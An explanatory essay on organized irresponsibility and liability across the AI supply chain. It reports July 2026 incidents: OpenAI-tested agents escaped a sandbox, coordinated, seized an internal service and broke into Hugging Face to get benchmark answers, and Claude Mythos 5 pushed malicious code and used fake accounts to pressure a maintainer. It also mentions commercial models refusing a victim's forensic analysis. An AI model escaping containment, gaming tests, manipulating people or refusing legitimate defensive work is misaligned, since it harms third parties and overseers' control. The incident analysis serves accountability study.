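# Organized irresponsibility in the AI supply chain and liability for catastrophic harm

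## What organized irresponsibility means and who supplies what in an AI system

Organized irresponsibility is an arrangement in which every participant has a defined job and nobody is accountable for what they jointly produce. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck popularized the term in the late 1980s, with chemical pollution and nuclear power in mind, and later applied it to financial markets. It raises the practical questions of who pays after a disaster with many contributors, and whether the prospect of paying made anyone more careful beforehand.

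Organized irresponsibility is a concern for artificial intelligence because few AI systems come from a single company. One firm designs the chips, a cloud company rents them out, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model on them, another firm adapts the model for a particular industry, and a bank or hospital uses the result. Together they make up the AI supply chain. If their joint product caused a disaster, five things could keep all of them from being held responsible: the loss is split into shares too small to worry anyone, contracts shift the risk to someone else, no company knows what the others know, nobody can trace the harm to its source, or the company at fault has no money.

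### From Mills to Beck

The phrase "organized irresponsibility" is older than Beck's use of it. *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) traces it to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who in 1951 called it "a leading characteristic of modern industrial societies everywhere." Mills argued that people in earlier societies knew who ruled them and could obey, fear or fight that person, whereas an employee or citizen facing a large corporation finds only offices and procedures. He thought managers and other staff who were neither greedy nor aggressive themselves could make a business act greedily by following its routines.

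Beck took the phrase "organized irresponsibility," which had described anonymous power, and applied it to hazards. In *World at Risk* (2008), he reserved "danger" for what nature does to people and "risk" for what follows from human decisions. He described manufactured risks as side effects of technical success. People cannot sense many of these risks, so those exposed find out only through scientific tests, usually conducted by experts whom somebody else employs.

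The full argument dates from *Gegengifte* (1988), which appeared in English as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. Beck wrote it to argue against Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, who had described modern society as a set of separate systems, each able to handle a problem only in its own terms: the economy in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt, science in truth. As Beck retold this view in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), an environmental threat that fits none of those terms does not exist for society, and the protesters who insist on it are the real disturbance. Beck accepted Luhmann's description but concluded that the threat is real and that a society with its work divided up in this way cannot cope with the dangers it produces.

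Beck was describing a situation in which responsibilities exist and anyone can look them up, which is nearly the opposite of nobody being in charge. Science, business, politics and law each answer for a part, while the threat is what Beck called a "coproduction" of them all. He called the first half of this situation *Zuständigkeit*, or competence, in the sense that a particular official is responsible for a file. The second half is *Unzurechenbarkeit*, translated as "impunity" in the English text, which means that nobody can attribute the outcome to anyone. The first helps to produce the second. For example, ten factories on a river might each discharge less than their permits allow and together still kill the fish. If the chemists measured correctly, the ministry issued lawful permits and the managers obeyed them, everyone involved can show a clean record for their own part.

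Beck saw a new form of organized irresponsibility in the financial crises of the 1990s and 2000s, because no trader or bank can redirect the flow of money and no government has authority over the whole market.

Courts do sometimes find a culprit, so it is unclear how literally to take Beck's claim. Galantino discusses the 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp plant in Turin, one of the worst workplace accidents in Italy's history. The trial revealed serious faults by individuals, but Galantino argues that focusing on guilty individuals obscures everyone else's contribution. That may be right, but the case is also evidence against the flat claim that nobody can be blamed for harm caused by complex organizations. Beck's thesis is more defensible if it means that the rules of proof and attribution determine whether anyone is held responsible for a joint harm.

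Beck had a name for those rules too. Karl Marx had explained power in capitalist society by the relations of production, that is, by who owns the factories and who has to work in them. Beck proposed that "relations of definition" do the same work in a society preoccupied with risk, and sorted them into four groups of questions:

- Who determines that a product is hazardous, and does responsibility lie with the people who create the risk, the people who profit from it or the people exposed to it?
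- What must anyone know about causes before a link between cause and effect counts as established, and who may demand information from whom?
- What counts as proof when all the available knowledge is disputed and probabilistic?
- Who decides on compensation?

Changing any of these answers moves losses from one group to another, even though the facts stay the same. For example, gaps in the science count against a family that has to prove which factory's chemical made a child ill, but they count against the factories if each one has to prove its chemical harmless. Liability law supplies many of these answers, so Beck's idea of organized irresponsibility is relevant to the details of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Beck also thought that the largest manufactured risks exceed what insurance can cover.

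### The problem of many hands

The term "organized irresponsibility" is often also used for a related idea, the "problem of many hands." The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), arguing that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he applied the idea to oil spills, bank failures and intelligence failures.

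On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Thompson argues that people in large organizations can still meet both conditions if we reject certain excuses. The most common is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse is valid for one person, it is valid for every possible replacement, and then no one is responsible for an act that somebody plainly committed. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result in the absence of some other sufficient act. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a cloud company might say that a rival would have rented out the same machines. Ignorance is also no excuse when a competent executive should have expected mistakes of that general kind, even without foreseeing the particular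 one.

Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has found and weighed every individual fault, the harm may still be far larger than the faults added together. Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance to monitor an organization's structure and change it, so that someone is responsible for the structure the next time harm occurs.

The problem of many hands requires only a number of contributors and a result out of proportion to what any of them did, so it can arise even on a committee of twelve with excellent rules. Organized irresponsibility, in Beck's sense, requires institutions: a division of competences, a standard of proof, and a law under which courts judge the guilt of one defendant at a time. A complete record of who did what would do much to solve Thompson's problem, but it would not help the families on the river, because the record there is already complete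 and shows ten lawful discharges.

In computing, the two ideas appear together. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits them for machine learning. The barriers are many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and ownership without liability, where companies hold property rights in software but decline to answer for what it does. Only the last is organized irresponsibility in Beck's sense, because it depends on what the law lets an owner disclaim.

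### The layers of the chain

A hospital group that uses an AI system to recommend drug doses relies on perhaps seven kinds of company to supply it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a company upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI work. The company that receives it is downstream. The description below runs from upstream to downstream.

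Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds machines for making them. These firms decide whom to sell their products to and how much to sell, but after delivery they have little control over how customers use them.

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud sells computing capacity for training and running models. It chooses its customers and sets its terms. It can halt a training run or a live service by closing the customer's account, but it does not normally choose what the model learns.

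Data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor find, label and grade the examples a model learns from. They can hold back a bad data set before delivery, but it is hard to take back once a model has trained on it.

**Base model.** The model developer decides how to train the general-purpose model, what to test it for and whether to release it. If the developer sells access to the model on servers it controls, it can later suspend a customer or withdraw the model. It cannot recall copies once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

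The company that hosts a model for a customer may be neither the model's maker nor its user. For example, Cen and colleagues recorded that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft Azure. A host can cut off a customer's access, and it often holds the logs.

**Fine-tuning.** A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, in this case on hospital records. This changes the model's behavior, sometimes including behavior the developer added for safety. The fine-tuner can decline to ship the result.

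**Application.** The application developer builds the product around the model and decides what the model may do, such as whether it may only read a patient's chart or also send orders to the pharmacy. The developer can require a human to approve each order and can withdraw the product.

**Use.** The hospital is the deployer, the organization that puts the system into use. It decides which patients the system covers and whether a pharmacist checks the doses, and it can switch the system off for its own wards within minutes. The patient had no part in building or deploying the system.

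Companies farther upstream therefore have less precise control over what they stop. A cloud company can shut down thousands of uses at once but struggles to identify the dangerous one, while the hospital can stop exactly the right use but only in its own building. Knowledge is also split. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a Microsoft-funded project, that developers know how their models can fail but not what they are used for, while users have the opposite problem. Beyond a point called the accountability horizon, a company cannot see who supplies it or who uses what it supplies.

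The names of the roles vary. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organization using it the "deployer," whereas Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model. Anyone comparing laws and contracts has to check whom each term refers to.

### How concentrated the chain is

The organizations in the real network are less neatly separated than a diagram of eight layers suggests. Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, searched month by month for public reports of their deals from November 2022 to October 2026, and had a language model extract every relationship the documents described. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organizations. Dropping the rarely mentioned ones left 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand.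 Forty-five were right on all five points checked, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could not check.

The resulting network has loops because companies sell to their own suppliers and invest in their own customers. Organizations can still be ranked by how far upstream they are in the flow of goods and services. Chip and infrastructure firms, led by TSMC, are at the top, and governments and business customers such as Uber and Salesforce are at the bottom. A breakdown of the links between companies also shows that ties are unevenly distributed.

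| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Computing and hardware has 740 companies but is as concentrated as a market of 18 companies with equal shares.

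These figures count publicly reported relationships, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would be more concentrated. However, their method inflates concentration somewhat, because a search that begins with 36 companies will find more ties to those 36 than to others. The researchers also report that concentration has risen over time, but their measures disagree. The top tenth's share rose, but so did the number of equal-sized companies in the last column, which points to a wider spread. The safe conclusion is that a small group of companies, with Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, has been involved in a very large part of the industry throughout.

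Some of these companies also operate at several layers of the supply chain. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, and xAI had bought the social network X the year before. xAI's Grok model runs features on X. One company therefore owns the data, computing power, model and application behind those features, and it could hardly blame an outside supplier for an accident. Other companies are linked by investment. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which had been preparing training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well. Cen and colleagues found reports of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in all 48 months they covered, and reports of the two companies supplying each other in 39 of them.

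Responsibility may then be less scattered than the diagram implies, and that seems right for a firm like SpaceX. Ownership stakes are weaker evidence of concentrated responsibility, because a shareholder ordinarily risks only what it paid for the shares and does not owe the company's debts. A cloud company can therefore finance a developer, sell it computing power and profit from its growth, yet not be a party to the case when someone sues the developer. Such stakes concentrate influence without shifting liability. There is almost no concentration downstream, where the hospitals, banks and small software firms number in the thousands.

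### Who owes what after an accident

Suppose that over one weekend the hospital group's system recommends double doses for patients with kidney disease, and 60 of them die. This is catastrophic harm, meaning a very large loss from one event. Several American bills and statutes set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The families sue the cloud company that rented out the machines, the developer of the base model, the fine-tuner that adapted it to dosing, and the hospital group. A court values the families' loss at $600 million.

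Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The families have to show, separately for each defendant, that it had a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused the deaths. They might show that the fine-tuner never tested the system on kidney patients and that the hospital let orders through without a pharmacist's check. The cloud company will probably owe nothing, since it is hard to say what a more careful cloud company would have done. If all four defendants took reasonable care, none is at fault and the families get nothing for the sixty deaths, as in the river example.

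Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took care. If the fine-tuner were strictly liable, thorough testing would be no defense. The families would still have to prove causation. In practice, strict liability covers only particular activities and defective products.

When more than one company is liable, the court has to divide the damages. Suppose the families are owed $600 million, and the court assigns 40 percent of the fault to the developer, 40 percent to the fine-tuner, 20 percent to the hospital and none to the cloud company. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so the developer pays $240 million and the hospital pays $120 million. The fine-tuner also owes $240 million, but it is a start-up with only $10 million, so the families receive a total of $370 million.

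With joint and several liability, the families may collect the entire $600 million from any one of the three, and they will choose the developer, which has the money. The developer may then seek contributions from the other two. It gets $120 million from the hospital and $10 million from the fine-tuner, so it ends up paying $470 million, nearly four fifths of the loss, although it bears only two fifths of the fault. That includes the $230 million of the fine-tuner's share that the fine-tuner does not pay, which the families would lose under the other rule.

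## Who answered for the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The hospital group and its sixty deaths are invented. In a real accident in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody died, but the accident had at least five contributors, and the culprit was unknown at first.

### How the intrusion unfolded

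OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, acting over many steps without a person directing them, in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

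According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place from July 11 to 13. The agents ran their own commands on the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell which model was behind them, or even whether it was commercial or freely downloadable. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators had first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face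 drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified those models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face completed the analysis with a Chinese model running on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their own network. On July 20, they found Hugging Face login credentials in files the agents had stored, and they called Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

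OpenAI and California disagree about who noticed the intrusion first. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. California later sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The dates in OpenAI's technical report support part of each account. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents misbehaving on its own systems, but its staff connected this with Hugging Face only after talking to the company, a week after the break-in had ended.

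The sources also differ on how long the attack lasted, because they count from different points. California says it lasted roughly two and a half days. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian, a user of the forum Tildes, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which gives the same figure for the time the agents spent inside its systems. However, the actions that Hugging Face recovered run from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13, or about four and a half days. OpenAI's account begins on July 8, when the agents reached the internet. The shorter figure is right for the time inside Hugging Face, but the longer ones are better for judging how much time OpenAI had to notice.

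OpenAI had much longer than that. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its restrictions, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

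### What each contributor controlled

OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, removed the safeguards, ran the network and decided when to resume. It accepts that its models carried out the attack and that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says that its product safeguards would have caught it. The claim about safeguards is a weaker defense than it may seem, because it Ieaves OpenAI, unlike the cloud company in the hospital example, with obvious precautions it could have taken. OpenAI has a system in which another model reviews an agent's risky actions, and it flagged most of the dangerous ones in preliminary experiments after the incident. OpenAI turned off safeguards on the grounds that they would hide what the models can do, but a monitor that only alerts the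 staff need not change the measurement.

The flawed software was JFrog's Artifactory, which supplies software packages to other programs. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog could not see what the agents did with it or switch it off. OpenAI had reported one flaw to JFrog on July 6, but the agents then used a different one. JFrog acknowledged the problem and fixed it. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. A flaw in a product does not prove that its maker was careless, and a plaintiff would have to show that reasonable testing would have found it.

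The tasks came from ExploitGym, whose developers have said, according to OpenAI, that some may be impossible. It is unclear when they first said so. OpenAI later confirmed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around it. They therefore contributed to the accident. But ExploitGym's developers had no say in how OpenAI ran the benchmark, and OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, which made those agents more likely to look for a way out.

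Hugging Face was the victim of the intrusion but also contributed to it. Its data-processing code had weaknesses that the agents used, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the public internet. After the break-in, which happened largely over a weekend, the company fixed the weaknesses, apologized for any disruption and changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. These details would matter if Hugging Face ever sued, because courts can reduce a victim's damages for its own carelessness. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not seem inclined to sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but a negligence claim would not require malice.

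The agents also used a program on Modal, a cloud provider, as a base for the attack. A Modal customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this in a statement to Reuters, reproduced in Willison (2026). He denied that anyone had compromised Modal's platform. OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's corrected account agree with his statement. This is the kind of clean record Beck had in mind, since Modal's service worked as designed and still helped the attack.

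JFrog and the benchmark's creators could offer similar defenses, each with some merit, but OpenAI could not, because it controlled the test in which all these contributions combined. It could have prevented the break-in on its own by stopping the test on June 27 or by not resuming it on July 7.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit also lists "Does 1-100" as defendants, a placeholder for people or companies the state may name later. Bonta did not name JFrog, Modal or the benchmark's authors. Hugging Face is not a party either, since Bonta brought the case on behalf of the people of California.

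The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while testing dangerous models without them. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

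Much of the July story is undisputed because OpenAI has published it. The state pleads the rest "based on information and belief", and no court had tested those allegations when the state filed. Bonta alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that it followed from a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

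Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a public update on July 28, OpenAI had written of "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The two statements may not conflict, since an agent can escape control without logging in to anyone's account, and OpenAI had another three and a half months to search its records. But the public cannot check, because OpenAI, according to Bonta, refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Beck asked who may demand information from whom, and in California the answer now depends partly on subpoenas.

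California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, give up profits from the practices and restore money that people and organizations lost. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled user as a violation would produce a far larger sum. Unless the court counts that way, the orders and the surrender of profits are the parts of the case that could change what OpenAI does.

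OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that OpenAI takes misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) seriously, has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and will keep working with the attorney general. The reply has some merit as a complaint about fairness but is weaker as a legal defense. Courts usually treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it, because an entire industry can be careless.

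### When the tester and the developer are different

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident the same month. It had set several models the exercise of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet.

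Most of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number at nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Two organizations contributed to this incident. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, and they ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay offline. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, so impossible tasks contributed to the incident in London as they had at OpenAI. In a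 statement quoted by The Record, AISI accepted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident.

The model's behavior was the other cause, and AISI had not trained the model. In October AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the technical work behind AISI's account, reports simulated replays of the exercise. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. That is evidence against Anthropic, because it suggests the fault was not simply a misunderstanding created by AISI's setup. But the researchers found similar results in other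 companies' models, which would make it harder to prove that Anthropic had taken less care than its competitors.

If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and thousands of businesses had lost data, a judge would have had to divide the damages between AISI and Anthropic. AISI could have prevented the loss by cutting off internet access, and Anthropic could perhaps have prevented it by training the model better. Each could truthfully have said that the accident would not have happened without the other, and there would have been no obvious way to weigh a network setting against a training method. In fact, both organizations investigated their own part and published the results, but neither was facing damages.

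Responsibility was even harder to see in four earlier incidents, which Anthropic found by searching its own records. In each, an outside partner had built the test, and Anthropic had told Claude, or let the partner tell it, that it had no internet access. A configuration error had in fact connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of the four occurred in January 2026. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic identified it only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

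### How much of this was organized irresponsibility

The Hugging Face case is a poor example of organized irresponsibility between companies. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, so it could not blame a customer for misusing the product or a supplier for most of the decisions that mattered. Contracts could do little to shift the risk, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. The harm was traceable because both companies had kept records that matched.

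Knowledge was much more divided. Hugging Face could see what the attacker did but not who it was, while OpenAI knew the agents were its own but not what they had done. This accountability horizon lasted until July 20. Knowledge was also divided inside OpenAI. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were using a shared service to communicate, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand what this meant. This is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. It matters for assigning blame to individuals, but it is no defense for the company, which a court treats as a single defendant.

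The case is also easy because nobody died, the damage was far below any of the thresholds for catastrophic harm, and OpenAI risked little by admitting what it had done. A developer whose agents had caused billions of dollars in losses would have more reason to wait for the victim to identify it from the logs.

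## Why sharing a loss among several companies weakens the reason to prevent it

OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by itself. The hospital example is more typical of the supply chain, because several companies could each have made the deaths less likely and several would each pay part of the damages. Dividing the damages can leave all of them with too little reason to be careful, even if every company can pay and the courts make no mistakes.

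Suppose the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital group can each spend $4 million on a precaution. The developer could test its base model on medical questions, the fine-tuner could test the adapted system on kidney patients, and the hospital group could pay pharmacists to check doses. Each precaution lowers expected harm by $9 million. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of a $900 million loss is $9 million in expected harm. Together the three precautions cost $12 million and prevent $27 million in expected harm.

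Now suppose the law makes each company bear a third of any loss, whether or not it was careful. If the fine-tuner spends its $4 million on precautions, expected harm falls by $9 million, but the fine-tuner's own expected liability falls by only $3 million, leaving it $1 million worse off. The other two companies face the same tradeoff, so none of the three takes precautions, and a net gain of $15 million is lost.

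A single company bearing the whole $9 million loss would take the $4 million precaution. Two companies splitting the loss equally would each do the same, since each would bear $4.5 million. With three companies, each share falls to $3 million, so none of them would take the precaution. A firm like SpaceX, which owns several layers of its own supply chain, therefore has a stronger reason to take care than three separate firms doing the same work.

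Joint and several liability would not help, because each company would still bear a third of the loss after the companies had reimbursed one another. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998) makes the general point that, under strict liability, joint and several liability creates the same incentives as several liability if all the defendants can pay.

### Why no division of the loss works

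Unequal shares work somewhat better. If the developer and the fine-tuner each bear half the loss and the hospital bears none, both companies save $4.5 million by acting, so they both act, but the hospital does nothing.

If each company's share depends only on the total loss, no way of dividing that loss will make all three careful. When one company skips its precaution, the total rises by $9 million. To deter the developer, the fine-tuner and the hospital from skipping, each one's bill must rise by at least $4 million when it skips. A court that sees only the total cannot tell which company skipped, so it would have to raise all three bills by that amount. The increases would add up to at least $12 million, but the loss has risen by only $9 million.

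Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved the general result for a team whose members share what they jointly produce. Call the team's output x, and let member i receive the payment sᵢ(x). The members receive everything, so the payments add up to x. Efficiency requires each member to work harder until one more dollar of output costs that member a dollar of effort. Members will go that far only if they keep the entire extra dollar. In symbols, sᵢ′, which is member i's share of one more dollar of output, has to equal 1 for every member. But because the payments add up to x, it is also true that

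s₁′ + s₂′ + … + sₙ′ = 1

and n ones add up to 1 only when the team has one member.

As Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, this short proof covers only smooth sharing rules. A team might instead use a rule with a jump, such as one that moves a large payment from one member to another when output falls below a target. The full proof rules these out too, using the same counting as the hospital example. If one member slacks off slightly and output falls by a dollar, that member has to lose about a dollar for slacking to be unattractive. The slacker could be anyone, so each of the n members has to lose about a dollar, but the team has only one dollar less to divide.

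A court might do better by basing each company's share on how much it contributed to the harm. Kornhauser and Revesz examine this rule with two firms that dump waste at the same landfill and pay in proportion to the amount they dump. The rule still deters too little if damage grows faster than the amount of waste. Suppose the damage is the square of the total tons dumped. If each firm dumps one ton, the damage is 4 and each pays 2. If one firm then doubles its dumping, the damage rises to 9 and that firm pays two thirds, or 6. Its extra ton adds 5 to the damage but only 4 to its own bill, and the other firm pays the remaining 1.

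One remedy is to collect more than the loss. Charging each firm for the damage that its own waste adds would fix the landfill problem, but at one ton each the two firms would pay 3 each, or 6 in total, for damage of 4. Holmstrom's solution for teams likewise relied on an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments need not add up to the output. In law, fines and punitive damages can help collect this extra amount. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) analyzes precautions that a company either takes or does not, as in the hospital example, and includes punitive rules under which some defendants pay more than the whole cost of the accident. Rasmusen (1987) quotes Mark Twain on a cruder version of this remedy. Twain thought French railroads had few accidents because somebody had to hang for each one, or at least be punished harshly enough to frighten the other officials.

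### How a negligence rule can repair the incentive

A negligence rule avoids the problem without collecting more than the loss, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the court regards the $4 million precaution as reasonable care, and the developer and the hospital have both taken it. If the fine-tuner has not, it is the only company at fault and pays for the full $9 million of expected harm its omission adds, so it would rather spend the $4 million. It makes the same choice if the others are careless too, because three careless companies splitting $27 million also pay $9 million each. So each company takes care whatever it expects the others to do.

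Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out, because the court looks at what each company did as well as the total loss. The court can also leave some of the loss with people outside the group, as it does here with the patients' families when every company was careful.

*Characterization of Efficient Simple Liability Rules* credits the American legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner with establishing the basic result for several injurers in 1980. Kornhauser and Revesz prove a version of it for the landfill, where the only stable outcome is that both firms take care. If one firm meets the standard, the other must pay for the full increase in damage from exceeding it, and so will not want to. If both were careless, together they would owe the full increase in damage, which is more than they gained by causing it, so at least one would have done better to comply.

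Their proof assumes joint and several liability, and the repair can fail under several liability. If a court assigned a third of the harm to each company because each played an equal part in causing it, the careless fine-tuner would pay only $3 million, and the two careful companies would owe nothing for the rest. Skipping the precaution would again be cheaper than taking it. If the court instead divided the loss by fault, the careless company would owe all of it and would still have reason to take the precaution. So a reform that replaces joint liability with several liability could be harmless or could undo the deterrent, depending on how the court calculates the shares. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) found that courts were using many different rules to divide damages and that several of them were inefficient.

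For the repair to work, the court also has to know which precautions were worth their cost, here that $4 million of testing would prevent $9 million of harm. If it sets the standard too low, companies will do only what the standard requires. It then has to establish whether each company met the standard and whether the omission caused the harm. In this example, the deterrent works only if the families can prove their case more than four times in nine. If they can prove the fine-tuner's omission only 40 percent of the time, the fine-tuner expects to pay $3.6 million and saves money by skipping the test. Courts have long experience of what a careful pharmacist does but very little of how a careful fine-tuner tests a model, so the incentive is probably stronger at the hospital than farther up the chain.

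### A warning that any one company could give

In the hospital example, each precaution removes its own part of the harm, but other precautions work only in combination. If all three were needed to avert the $27 million loss, a company that trusted the other two to take theirs would compare the $4 million cost of its own precaution with its $9 million share of the loss, and would take the precaution. Sharing the loss would therefore not stop the companies from acting, as long as each trusted the others to act.

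In the opposite case, one company's action is enough. Suppose a base model has a dangerous flaw, and the host, the fine-tuner and several application developers have all noticed it. Any one of them could warn the others, but doing so would take staff time, create legal risk and lose some of the model developer's goodwill, so each would prefer that another company did it.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, turned this situation into a game and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders in emergencies. Let N companies each avoid a loss of b if anyone gives the warning, and let giving it cost c, which is less than b. The companies decide at the same time and without consulting one another. If all of them behave alike, each must be indifferent between warning and staying silent, since otherwise all of them or none of them would warn,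 and any one company would then do better to switch. Call the chance that a given company stays silent q. A company that warns gets b − c for certain. A company that stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, so on average it gets b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives

q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Diekmann (1993) gives the same formula in different notation. The chance that all N companies stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The results below are for a warning that costs a quarter of what it saves each company.

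| Companies that could warn | Chance that each one warns | Chance that nobody warns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

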